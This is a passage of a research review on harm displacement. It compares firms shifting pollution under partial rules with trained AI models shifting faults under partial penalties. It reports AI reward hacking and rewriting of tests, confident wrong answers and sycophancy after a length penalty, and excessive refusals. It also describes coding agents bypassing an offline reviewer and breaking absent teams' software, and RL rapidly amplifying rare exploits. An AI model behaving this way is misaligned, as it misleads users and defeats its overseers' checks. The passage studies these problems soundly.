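The largest study of this kind is about energy use in China. The government's Top 1,000 programme, announced in 2006, covered 1,008 industrial firms that used 47% of the country's industrial energy. The government selected them by their energy use in 2004, so no firm could get off the list by shrinking. It wanted them to become more efficient, but efficiency was hard to monitor, and in practice officials gave each firm a quota for its total energy use.

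*Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares these firms with other large energy users that the government did not regulate until 2012. The regulated firms cut their energy use by about 16% and their output by about 20%. Their efficiency did not improve relative to the other firms. The estimates are consistent with a gain of at most 4%, compared with an official goal of 20%.

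Many of the regulated firms belonged to conglomerates, groups of companies linked by ownership, and part of their lost output moved to other companies in the group. Chen and colleagues traced these links through business registration records. Each regulated firm had on average 2.45 affiliates in the same narrow industry, each about 19% of its size, and these affiliates grew by about 13%. Multiplying the three numbers gives an increase equal to 6% of the regulated firm's output. The regulated firm's own output fell by 14.5% in the comparable set of estimates, so about 40% of the loss moved to affiliates.

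Affiliates in related but different industries did not grow. This is good evidence that the groups were moving production, because an economic boom or a change in government favour would probably have helped all of a group's companies. A group that has to make less cement can make up the difference at another cement works, but not at a glass factory.

The affiliates were too small to make up the whole loss, and unrelated competitors took some of the business. The programme raised output at unregulated firms outside the groups by 7% to 8%. Chen and colleagues built a model of the whole industry to estimate the net effect. The cuts at regulated firms alone come to about 100 million tons of coal equivalent a year. After counting the growth of affiliates and competitors, the net saving is 48 million tons, or about 4% of the energy used in the targeted energy-intensive industries.

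Leakage explains only part of the other 52 million tons, because the 100 million figure overstates the cut. It comes from comparing regulated firms with competitors that were growing because of the programme. In the model, regulated firms' output fell by about 14% instead of 20%. The programme still saved a lot of energy despite heavy leakage.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a rule that capped each conglomerate's total energy use. It saved 10% more energy than the actual programme for the same loss of welfare. Under the actual programme, conglomerates moved production from their most productive firm to smaller, less productive ones to avoid the quota. A conglomerate-wide cap removes the reason to do that. It would require the government to monitor additional firms, but fewer than a fifth as many as it added when it expanded the programme in 2012. In the simulation, adding more firms to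 the existing programme did not improve the balance between energy saved and output lost. A tax on all energy use did only slightly better than the cap on conglomerates, so most of the benefit of covering all energy use came from covering the firms to which production was most likely to move.

The regulated firms could have avoided this by becoming more efficient, but that was expensive. They ran mainly on coal, and a real improvement would have meant buying long-lived electric machines. Coal was cheap, and firms could not be sure that the government would keep its policy long enough for the machines to pay off.

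The programme also moved pollution that it did not regulate. *Intra-firm pollution leakage and redistribution of pollution exposure* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports 27% leakage of sulphur dioxide and coarse dust from regulated plants to affiliates. Fine-particle pollution rose around the affiliates, many of which were in disadvantaged rural areas with less developed medical services and little health insurance. As a result, the share of health costs that moved was larger than the share of pollution that moved.

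Gibson's leakage rate probably overstated the damage, but the Chinese rate understated it. Chen and colleagues found that production had not shifted disproportionately to densely populated or already polluted areas. This is compatible with what Jia and colleagues found, because a village with few people and clean air can still have poor medical care.

### Studies that found no shift, or a fall in both harms

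Before Gibson, at least three studies had tested whether American air rules pushed pollution into water or land, and none found that they did. The earliest, *Cross-Media Pollution* (Sigman 1996), covers chlorinated solvents, which factories use for jobs such as cleaning grease off metal. In its data from 1987 to 1990, limits on air emissions were associated with less solvent waste, perhaps because plants used less solvent altogether. But higher costs for disposing of hazardous waste were associated with more air emissions.

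The same two harms were therefore complements under one policy and substitutes under the other. This makes sense because a factory that has to keep solvent out of the air may switch to another cleaner, which also reduces the waste. But if it has to pay more for disposal, it can let more of the solvent evaporate, which costs nothing. Whether a penalty displaces harm can thus depend on which of the two harms the rule-maker penalises, so we can infer little about one direction from a finding about the other.

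Greenstone (2003) studied the iron and steel industry between 1987 and 1997. In counties that had violated the limits on lead, particulates or ozone, the industry's total releases of the relevant pollutants fell. Releases to the air fell about as much as all other releases combined. This is a co-benefit, meaning that a rule also reduced a harm it did not target. In Holland's study of Californian power stations, unregulated carbon dioxide emissions fell mainly because the plants ran less. Greenstone had no data on output, but found some indirect evidence that steelmakers also polluted less per ton of steel.

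The third study is a 2009 working paper by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran on volatile organic compounds from chemical manufacturers. According to Gibson, it used employment as a stand-in for output and found no increase in releases to water or land.

Gibson gives two main reasons why studies like the last two might have missed an effect. One is that they treated every plant in a violating county as regulated. If regulators press only the plants near the monitor, the average mixes a few plants that changed a lot with many that didn't change. For example, if one of ten equally polluting plants doubles its water pollution and the other nine don't change theirs, the county's total rises by only a tenth.

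The other reason is that they measured yearly changes in emissions instead of levels. A plant typically cuts its emissions once, over a few years, and then stays at the new level. If it halves its emissions in two years and holds them there for eight more, the average drop over the decade is about 7% a year, which is hard to detect in noisy data. Comparing levels would show the full 50% drop.

To test this, Gibson applied the earlier methods to the newer data. The estimated cut in air emissions fell from 38% to between about 1% and 8%, similar to the earlier studies' estimates. With county status as the measure of regulation, the changes in other media became too small to distinguish from zero. This is a convincing reason not to treat the older results as proof that nothing moved, since a method that can barely detect a rule's direct effect is unlikely to detect its side effects. Soliman's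 data support the same conclusion. Privately owned plants did not cut their emissions in response to the ozone rules, and when Soliman included them, the estimated leakage was no longer statistically significant.

Gibson's explanation works less well for Greenstone's study, because mixing in unaffected plants can shrink a rise but can't turn it into the fall that Greenstone found. Greenstone studied iron and steel, which belong to the same metals industry in which Gibson found that water pollution tripled. One possible explanation is that the metals plants in Gibson's study also cut their releases to land by 78%, so a combined total for water and land might fall even while water pollution rose. Another is that steel production fell in the regulated counties, which would lower every kind of release. Both explanations are guesses. Greenstone's reductions seem to have been small, so they are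 weak evidence of a true co-benefit, but they still count against assuming that air and water pollution are always substitutes.

### A carbon price that firms met by investing

The most persuasive case of firms not moving their pollution comes from France. The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, requires more than 12,000 power stations and factories to hand over a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The number of permits is limited, and firms can trade them. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, matched regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones, using government surveys of the fuel each firm burned. Emissions at the regulated firms fell relative to those at the unregulated firms, by 14% in the system's first phase, up to 2007, and by 16% in the second, from 2008 to 2012.

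The researchers then checked whether the missing emissions had moved elsewhere. If regulated firms had handed production to sister companies or lost it to competitors, their output and employment should have fallen, but the researchers detected no fall in either. If the firms had started buying carbon-heavy parts from abroad, their imports should have grown or become more carbon-intensive, but neither happened. The firms also did not replace the fuel they burned with purchased electricity. They did invest in cleaner production processes, and their stock of buildings and machinery seems to have grown by 8% to 10%.

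"No detectable fall" does not rule out a fall, because the sample contained at most 252 regulated firms and the estimates are imprecise. The margin of error allows a fall in output of up to a fifth in the first phase but only about 6% in the second, so the later evidence is much better. Soliman also reports that in a 2018 draft of the same research, emissions fell significantly only at firms whose plants were all regulated. Its authors thought this might reflect leakage, although the evidence for leakage was not statistically significant. The published study found no evidence of outsourcing, but it could have missed small amounts of leakage.

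Colmer and colleagues explain the result with a model in which a firm can pay once for equipment that uses less energy. While the carbon price is low, the equipment isn't worth buying, so the firm produces a little less instead. Above a certain price the firm buys the equipment, which lowers both its emissions and its running costs, so it has no reason to move production elsewhere. The clean method became the cheapest one available, so the assumption in the argument about agents, that harm elsewhere is cheaper, was false in this case.

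The French firms could also buy permits when cutting emissions was too expensive. Permits cost around €30 at their highest, and manufacturers received most of theirs free. The Chinese firms had no such option, so a firm that had reached its energy quota had to become more efficient, make less or shift production. Some of the difference between the two countries may therefore come from the kind of rule rather than the cost of clean equipment.

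### What separates large leakage from none

Leakage was large when the company already had somewhere else to put pollution or production. The plants Gibson studied discharged more through outlets they already used, and the Chinese groups expanded affiliates that already made the same product. Companies did not shift pollution or production when the alternative could not do the same job, as with affiliates in another industry. This condition describes the option set, meaning the methods available for doing the work and what each one costs.

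A firm's options also depend on whether its product can be shipped. This matters most for leakage between places, since a plant that sends its waste to the river instead of the air can keep serving the same local customers. The direct evidence comes from a single working paper, but the Chinese results support the underlying idea that production moves only to a site that can fill the same orders.

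The cost of clean technology is also part of the option set. It is the condition closest to the assumption we are testing, but the evidence for it is the least direct. None of these studies compares firms that differ only in the cost of becoming clean. The contrast between French manufacturers with affordable clean equipment and Chinese ones tied to coal is suggestive, but the two groups faced different rules in different economies. The cost also depends partly on how long firms expect the rule to last, because a machine that pays for itself over ten years is a bad purchase if the rule may disappear in three.

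Common ownership, by contrast, is a feature of the firm. A company that owns both plants keeps the sales when it moves production from one to the other, so it has a reason to do so. Pollution can also move without common ownership if competitors take over the lost business, as they did in China. The American studies found very little of this. Gibson detected no rise in emissions at unregulated plants in states with more regulated ones, and Soliman found a rise of about 0.9% for every ten additional regulated plants within 200 km. Productivity, another feature of the firm, seems to matter mainly when moving the pollution means building a new plant.

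Replacing the managers with an AI agent would not change the available options if the agent knew the same methods. An agent running a concrete company would face the same haulage costs, so it would probably not shift production to distant plants either. Common ownership is different because it varies between firms but is almost automatic within a single agent. If a single score rewards the agent for the finished work regardless of how it gets done, the agent is in the same position as a company that owns both plants.

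## Whether trained models move harm when only some of it is penalised

Training experiments can test the first two premises of the argument about agents, which are that the agent pursues its score and that it can keep that score more easily by causing an unlisted harm than by working cleanly. The most careful experiment so far penalised a language model for long answers.

### A penalty on length

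Lamparth and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a freely available language model with about 3 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. At each step of training, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, and a larger reward model scored them. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\text{score} = \text{reward model's score} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens in the answer}}{100}$$

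Training made answers more likely when they scored above their group's average. With the weight $\lambda$ at 8, an answer of 170 tokens (words or parts of words) loses 2.7 fewer points than one of 204 tokens, so the shorter answer scores higher overall unless the reward model scores the longer one more than 2.7 points higher. The researchers trained twelve models for 600 steps each, four with different random seeds at each of the weights 0, 4 and 8. They tested every model on questions not used in training.

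| | Before training | Weight 0 | Weight 4 | Weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers dropped when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. The last row measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It shows the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones after the user questioned them. Neither MMLU accuracy nor sycophancy changed significantly.

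The runs at weight 0 differed from the others only in lacking the penalty, and their confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training. The penalty therefore explains why the model got 59% of the TriviaQA questions wrong at weight 8 instead of 44%.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With only four runs at each weight, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at weight 8 is 0.29 to 0.52, though this is entirely below the interval for the runs without a penalty. At weight 4, the changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also used only one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

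The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because the model gave more wrong answers. Its confidence rose by only 0.04, so "overconfidence" is a slightly misleading name for what happened. Confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%.

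Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to how models express uncertainty. An uncertain model tends to add qualifications, which lengthen its answer, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. A length penalty therefore lowers the score for hedging, and the model can recover points by sounding sure. This plausibly explains the rise in confidence, but it explains the extra errors less well, because removing a qualification doesn't change the claim it was attached to. The researchers did not check whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers drove the change. Some of the harm may therefore be a by-product of the penalty, like the dirty water from a scrubber, rather than an easier way to earn points.

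There were other ways to earn points. An independent audit cited by Lamparth and colleagues tested 17 features of answers on the same reward model and found 10 that the reward model favoured but a second AI judge marked down. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. Miao and others (2025), whom Lamparth and colleagues also cite, trained three larger models with the same kind of length penalty and found that the remaining fault was excessive refusal to answer. But they did not compare these refusals with those of an unpenalised model, so the refusals could be residual harm.

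### Telling a cure from a shift

Lamparth and colleagues classify what can happen when a developer corrects one flaw in a reward. They compare models trained on the original and corrected rewards to see whether the quality of the answers changed and whether any other unwanted feature changed. Unwanted features, such as length or a confident tone, don't in themselves make an answer better.

| Quality of answers | No other unwanted feature changed | Another unwanted feature changed |
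|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

They put the length penalty at weight 8 in the bottom right cell, taking TriviaQA accuracy as quality and confidence as the other feature.

These categories don't match displacement exactly. If wrong answers count as a harm, a penalty that produces more of them has displaced harm, even if the result falls under overcorrection in the table. The categories also don't distinguish increases in the other feature from decreases. If a length penalty improved the answers and also made the model less sycophantic, the result would count as contaminated success, even though length and sycophancy would then be complements and the side effect would be desirable.

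Developers usually check a correction on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers assembled beforehand. They might count how often the corrected reward model still ranks the better answer first, or test whether its scores still rise with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no one can use a score computed from such a set to distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if they know the true quality of every answer in it.

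The proof imagines four starting models that share a reward model, a correction and an audit set, and shows that training produces a different one of these outcomes in each. In the simplified setting of the proof, where every feature follows a bell curve, the change in some other feature $j$ comes out as

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{c}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(j, \text{length})$$

Here $c$ is the reward per unit of length that the correction takes away, and $\beta$ is how strongly training holds the model to its starting version. The covariance is positive if $j$ tends to be higher in the starting model's longer answers, and negative if it tends to be lower in them. Making answers shorter raises confidence if the starting model's short answers are its confident ones, and lowers it if its long answers are. An audit set made of other answers doesn't contain this information, however large it is.

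The equation gives substitutes and complements a concrete meaning for a trained model. Two faults are substitutes if the model's existing ways of avoiding one tend to involve the other. The reward for confidence doesn't appear in the equation, so in this setting an unlisted fault can grow without earning any points, because it accompanies behaviour that does earn them.

The length-penalty runs offer a rough check on this. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. By the equation, a length penalty should therefore increase sycophancy, but in the training runs it had no significant effect. The analysis and the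 training runs measured sycophancy differently, and the trained model already gave up most of its correct answers when challenged, which left little room for an increase. Still, the correlation found in one group of models poorly predicted the effect of training on a different model.

The correlation between score and length across all prompts can be a misleading test of whether a correction for length bias has worked. Lamparth and colleagues applied a correction published by Huang and others (2025) to five reward models and had each one pick the best of 64 answers to every prompt. Across all the prompts together, the average correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among the 64 answers to a single prompt, which are the only ones that compete with each other, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and most of the reward models now favoured short answers.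 With one reward model, accuracy on maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Another published correction did better, improving the chosen answers for four of the five reward models on general prompts. These tests didn't measure any other unwanted feature, however, so they can't show whether the correction made another one worse.

A second theorem shows that researchers can tell the outcomes apart if they measure quality and all the other unwanted features in the answers of both trained models. Measuring all of them is hard, and Lamparth and colleagues accept that in practice such a test can rule out substitution only among the features that someone chose to measure.

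Even this partial evidence is rare. Of the 30 published correction methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, five lowered the quality of answers in at least one setting. Another twelve raised it, but their papers did not report enough about other features. Papers on the remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the effect on quality. The lack of reported displacement in this literature is therefore very weak evidence about how often it happens.

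### Trained models don't maximise their reward

Critics object to treating a trained model as if it searched for the highest-scoring option and took it. They argue that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already produces and that happens to score well, and that training usually stops long before the model has found the best option.

The objection is correct as a description of training. The models in the length experiment had 600 steps of practice, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and lost reward for drifting away from their starting version. Even with unlimited practice, training with such a term doesn't lead to a pure maximiser. The ideal result, which Lamparth and colleagues use in their proofs, is

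$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{starting probability} \times e^{\,\text{score}/\beta}$$

so an option's final share depends on how often the model used it to begin with as well as on its score.

The chemical plant from earlier, without its noisy method, shows how much difference this makes. The air-polluting method A scores 5 points a unit, the water-polluting B scores 4 and the clean C scores 2. The air penalty lowers A's score to 1. Suppose that before training the agent uses A for 80% of its units, B for 1% and C for 19%. The table gives the shares after training with a high $\beta$, which keeps the agent close to its original shares, and with a low one.

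| Method | β = 2, no penalty | β = 2, air penalty | β = 0.5, no penalty | β = 0.5, air penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (air) | 94.3% | 69.1% | 99.8% | 12.8% |
| B (water) | 0.7% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 64.7% |
| C (clean) | 5.0% | 27.0% | 0.1% | 22.5% |

A maximiser would switch entirely from A to B, giving a leakage rate of 100%. With the high $\beta$, the agent mostly keeps using A, and most of the units it gives up go to the clean method, C, because it was already more likely to use C than B. Only about an eighth of the air pollution it avoids reappears in the water. With the low $\beta$, the leakage rate is about 74%.

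The objection therefore changes how much displacement we should expect, but we still have reason to expect some. Displacement only requires training to make higher-scoring behaviour more common, which it did in the length experiment, where answers became shorter at weight 4 and shorter again at weight 8. The example also suggests that harder training will displace more harm when the dirty alternative outscores the clean one, and that the model's starting habits matter most when training is light.

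The objection affects only one of the two theorems. The proof that an audit set is insufficient assumes the ideal formula. The proof that measuring trained models is sufficient only compares the averages of two models' answers, so it needs no assumption about how training produced those models.

### When correcting one fault improves others

Models can also depart from score-seeking in a way that is better for developers. Training sometimes changes a model's behaviour well beyond the cases it covers, so a correction can also reduce faults that nobody targeted.

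Deliberately training a model on computer code with security flaws can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small amount of further training on correct answers suppressed the bad behaviour, even when those answers came from a different subject. The paper limits this claim to emergent misalignment, and a model that has just learned bad behaviour from a narrow set of examples may be unusually easy to correct.

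*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes an experiment that began with no such damage. A model rewarded for beneficial behaviour on health questions only also improved on tests of other kinds of misconduct outside health. This is hard to explain if a policy is just a list of options and their scores, and it suggests that some faults are complements because they share a cause. But the reward was for good conduct in general, though only within health. A penalty on a single symptom, such as length, may not affect the shared cause.

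A single training method can also reduce some faults while increasing another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took 108 models that researchers had trained to misbehave in various ways and trained them further to give similar answers to related questions. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment generally decreased, while sycophancy increased. The method doesn't penalise any particular fault, so this isn't displacement by a penalty. Africa and Mani think the main cause was a shift in the training data that the method generates, which suggests that an off-target change need not come from optimising for a higher score.

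Some results from research on social bias look like displacement but probably have another cause. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested techniques for removing one kind of stereotype at a time, using a score that combines language ability with freedom from stereotypes. Techniques aimed at racial bias lowered the score for professions by 3.2 points on average, but they also lowered the score for race by 1.7 points. Techniques aimed at professions lowered the score for professions by about 3.2 points. Because scores also fell in the targeted categories, the simplest explanation is that the techniques damaged the model.

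### Agents that can break other people's things

These models only answered questions. The nearest thing to a test with working agents is *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), in which two AI coding agents, Alice and Bob, worked on a shared codebase. Each agent owned some of the files and could edit only those. If Alice needed a change to one of Bob's files, she was supposed to ask a reviewer. The researchers then took the reviewer offline. Bob still had permission to edit his own file for Alice, and he often did, which Choudhury and colleagues call a favour. Neither agent earned anything for helping the other.

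Some tasks were traps, in which the obvious edit would break software belonging to a team that wasn't present. In one, Alice's service needed to handle 1,000 items at a time, but the shared limit was 100. Raising the shared limit broke another team's service, while adding a separate limit for Alice's service did no harm. Every trap had a safe solution of this kind.

In the penalty test, the researchers told the agents that they would lose 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed, the same amount an agent earned for passing one of its own. The agents also saw a running record of their losses. The penalty appeared only in the instructions and involved no training, so the experiment shows how an already trained model responds to a stated penalty. It used one model, GPT-6 Luna, in 20 runs of 10 trap tasks.

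With the penalty, Bob did favours on 70.5% of tasks, down from 77.5%, and the share of those favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, so harmful favours fell from 34% of tasks to 17%. Most of this drop came from choosing safer edits. If Bob had done fewer favours but the same share had caused harm, harmful favours would have fallen only to 31% of tasks, so doing fewer favours accounts for about 3 of the 17 percentage points. That smaller part looks like a firm cutting its output. Alice also completed fewer of her tasks, and in one case the agents gave up a favour that would have been harmless.

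Most of this is true abatement, and the task design helps explain it. A safe edit earned Alice as many points as a harmful one, so the clean method took little more than some extra thought. The agents were like the French manufacturers who could afford cleaner equipment. The experiment doesn't show what the agents would have done if the safe edit had also failed some of Alice's own tests.

Part of the improvement in the penalty condition may also have come from information, because those agents learned when they had done damage. In another condition, Choudhury and colleagues imposed no penalty but gave the agents reports showing which edits had broken which tests. Harmful favours fell to 18% of tasks, while favours overall rose to 87%.

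The results show some signs of displacement, though none is conclusive. Under the penalty, favours that Alice had asked Bob for fell from 41% of tasks to 24%, while favours that Bob volunteered after seeing a request meant for the reviewer rose from about 37% to 47%. A similar shift appeared in a separate test on a mix of traps and harmless tasks, in which the researchers told the agents to send requests only to the reviewer. Requested favours fell from about 34% of tasks to zero, and volunteered ones rose from about 52% to 61%. That would be a leakage rate of roughly 28%.

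This figure probably overstates how much behaviour moved. The researchers counted a favour as requested whenever Alice had asked Bob directly, even if he would have stepped in without being asked. Once the direct requests stop, the same favour counts as volunteered, even though Bob has done nothing different. Volunteering also isn't obviously worse than granting a request, since both bypass the reviewer. Telling the agents to edit only what their own tasks required stopped favours altogether, but Alice's work then stopped too.

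Another possible sign of displacement comes from a single task about a message queue. Without the penalty, Bob gave one service a larger share of the queue's capacity, which slowed down all the others. With the penalty, he also raised the stated total capacity from 1,200 to 1,680, and the other teams' tests passed. But he only changed a number in a file, and the benchmark doesn't check whether the hardware could support it. In a real company, the harm might have moved from a failing test to an overloaded machine.

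*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark of text adventure games that labels choices for deception, killing, stealing and other violations. Agents trained only to earn points committed 62% more violations than a player choosing at random. The researchers then steered the agents away from one kind of violation at a time, without further training, by giving equal weight to the agent's preferences and the output of a program that recognises that kind. On average, total violations fell to the random player's level, which suggests that the different kinds are complements, meaning that reducing one tends to reduce the others.

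The points are less encouraging, because the original agents averaged about 30, the steered ones 16 and the random player 12. An agent that plays almost randomly will commit about as many violations as a random player, whatever the steering was aimed at. Holland found the same problem in California, where unregulated emissions fell because the power stations were running less.

Mujtaba and colleagues compared these agents with one that was penalised during training, which did much better. It kept almost 28 points and committed only 6% more violations than the random player, and every kind of violation measured fell. But the penalty covered immoral acts, harm to other characters and the pursuit of power, which is nearly everything the benchmark records. The result is good evidence that a broad penalty can work without making an agent useless, but it leaves almost no unpenalised harm in which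 displacement could show up.

### From overconfident answers to physical damage

No published experiment seems to have trained an agent with a penalty on one physical side effect and then measured another. We have to use the length experiment as a substitute, and how good a substitute it is depends on the kind of side effect.

The experiment is most relevant to harms caused by what a model says. A person who acts on a confident wrong answer suffers a real harm, so here the experiment is a small example of the problem itself. A company that penalises its customer-service agent for long replies could reasonably worry about the same shift.

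For physical harm, the experiment supports the first premise much better than the second. It shows that a modest penalty can change behaviour that the penalty doesn't mention, but not that a robot or a factory controller would have an easy, harmful alternative, which depends on its surroundings. A language model can change its tone in any answer with almost no effort, whereas an agent running a concrete works still has to pay for haulage. The source of the reward also differs. The reward model probably rewarded confidence, but a robot gets no reward for shorting out a socket, so it would do so only if the socket lay on a convenient route.

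In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish exploiting surface features, such as length and flattery, from exploiting an agent's environment, for example by rewriting the tests that check its work. They expect models to progress from the first to the second as they become more capable. If they are right, experiments on tone and length will become less and less useful for predicting what the most capable agents do. However, their prediction is about cheating on the measure, not about side effects.

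A better test could use an existing simulation, *DCcluster-Opt* (Guillen-Perez, Naug and colleagues, 2025), in which an AI scheduler assigns computing jobs to data centres around the world. The simulation uses real records of weather, electricity prices and the carbon emissions of local power grids. It measures carbon emissions, energy costs, missed deadlines and water use, and researchers can set the weight on each in the reward. Guillen-Perez and colleagues trained all their reinforcement-learning agents on the same combined reward, so they did not compare agents with different penalties.

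A displacement test would train one set of schedulers on cost and deadlines alone and another with a carbon penalty added, then compare how much water each set used. The penalty might raise water use by sending jobs to places with clean electricity and hot weather, where cooling takes more water, or it might lower it by cutting total energy use and so the need for cooling. Because the simulation records where each job ran, researchers could see whether any extra water use came from moving work between sites. Gibson had to infer this kind of displacement from the annual reports of thousands of plants.

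## How widely firms and AI optimizers search for alternatives

An agent can move harm only to a method it has considered. In the chemical plant example, after air pollution is penalized, an agent that knows only the air-polluting method A and the clean method C switches to C. An agent that also knows the water-polluting method B or the noisy method E switches to one of those instead, moving the harm to water or noise. The two agents have the same reward and costs but differ in search breadth, the set of options a firm or agent considers.

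Search breadth is different from capability, because an agent might run method B well if told to, yet never try it. It is also different from cost, because a manager who decides that moving the factory to another county is too expensive has still considered that option.

Wider search doesn't always lead to more displacement. Suppose the plant agent starts with A and has the same chance of finding each of B, E and C, independently of the others. After the air penalty, it uses the highest-scoring method it has found. The table shows how often each result occurs when the clean method takes 4 points off each unit, as before, and when it takes off only 1.5, which makes it the best choice.

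| Clean method takes off | Chance of finding each method | Still pollutes the air | Moves the harm to water or noise | Goes clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 20% | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| 4 points | 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 4 points | 90% | 0.1% | 99% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 points | 20% | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| 1.5 points | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 1.5 points | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% |

An agent that searches widely nearly always ends up with the lowest-cost method. Wider search therefore makes displacement almost certain when that is a dirty method and nearly eliminates it when that is the clean one.

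For a model in training, considering an option means producing it at least once, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses this idea to predict which flaws in an AI judge a model will learn to exploit. It gives each flaw an "exposure":

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

$N$ is the number of answers the model writes per training step, $p$ is the share of them that use the flaw, and $a$ is the chance that the judge accepts such an answer. If the model writes 256 answers per step, 1% of them use the flaw, and the judge accepts half of those, the flaw is rewarded 1.28 times per step on average. If only one answer in 100,000 uses the flaw, it is rewarded about once every 390 steps even when the judge always accepts it, so a short training run may never reinforce it.

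Even a rare exploit can become dominant once it appears in training. Many training methods score each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. On a hard prompt, the exploit may be the only answer that earns any reward, so training strongly reinforces it. *SimHack* (2026) likewise warns that reinforcement learning can discover initially rare hacks and rapidly amplify them.

### What narrows a firm's search

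Firms usually start from the plants and equipment they already have. Some of the resulting limits are costs that an AI agent running the plant would also face. Gibson notes, for example, that moving a plant to get away from an air monitor would be prohibitively expensive.

Permits affect how widely a plant searches. The state sometimes prescribes a particular technology, but when it doesn't, EPA or the state may tell the plant the likely cost of different methods, so a manager may hear about options she would not have thought of. But the state tries to avoid any method that would let a plant repeatedly plead special circumstances. Once the county meets the limit again, the state has to submit a maintenance plan for at least ten more years, which makes most of the requirements effectively permanent. A plant that has settled on a scrubber then has little reason to look for alternatives.

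The available technologies also matter, and Gibson points out that they may partly reflect the clean air and clean water laws, which have existed in roughly their present form since the early 1970s. A plant manager may do very little searching, but she can choose from methods her industry has developed over decades. A newly trained agent may not have a comparable set of methods to choose from.

### Loopholes and refunds that firms leave unused

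If firms always considered every profitable option, an agent could not search more widely than they do. American fuel-economy rules offer one test of whether firms do this. For two decades up to 2010, the cars a company sold in a year had to average 27.5 miles per gallon. A company that fell short could face a fine of $50 per car, later $55, for each mile per gallon of the shortfall. But the rules credited cars that could run on either petrol or an ethanol blend with far better mileage than they achieved. According to the Mackinac Center, a think tank, 87% of these vehicles went to states where at most 1% of filling stations sold the blend. Making cars able to run on the blend therefore helped companies comply while saving hardly any fuel.

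Jacobsen (2012), in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, cites evidence that automakers used this loophole only in part, even though it was very cheap. Jacobsen's main explanation is that petrol was expensive, so the standard hardly constrained companies and they had little need of extra credit. Jacobsen also mentions a possible problem inside the firm, such as the managers who could add the equipment gaining nothing from doing so.

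Anderson and Sallee (2011), who report this evidence in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, interpret it differently. They assume that a company uses the loophole until a further credit costs as much as a real improvement in fuel economy, and on that basis estimate that tightening the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost automakers only $9 to $27 per vehicle. On their reading, the automakers had compared all their options carefully. None of these explanations involves overlooking the loophole, which was part of the published rules. The case shows that firms don't always use a cheap loophole fully, but it is weak evidence that they search narrowly.

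Tax refunds provide better evidence. A company that makes a loss can sometimes claim back tax it paid in earlier years. In *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, Zwick (2021) examined 1.2 million observations from US corporate tax returns and found that only 37% of eligible firms claimed their refund. A simple comparison of costs and benefits could not explain the low rate. Zwick then studied firms that switched tax preparers, or whose preparer died or moved away, and found that sophisticated preparers made small firms more likely to claim. The refund was available whoever prepared the return, so some firms probably missed it or did not know how to claim it.

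Large firms seem to overlook less than small ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Zwick attributes low take-up among large firms to the way refund claims interact with audits and other parts of the tax code, which are drawbacks of claiming rather than oversights. Claims also covered a larger share of the money than of the firms. In 2008 and 2009, companies claimed $68 billion of the $124 billion in refunds they were eligible for, or 55%, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The Chinese energy study and Soliman's study of the ozone rules covered large or publicly listed companies, so their leakage estimates may need less correction for narrow search than the 37% figure suggests.

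### Training a language model inside 72 rule systems

The most direct test of how widely an AI optimizer searches for loopholes comes from Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they took a real regulation, such as a US rule on share trading by company insiders, and removed the amendments officials had made to close its loopholes. They then checked whether a model would rediscover those loopholes. Another 20 systems were synthetic, with planted loopholes, and the last 20 were versions of the synthetic systems rewritten to take place in fictional worlds.

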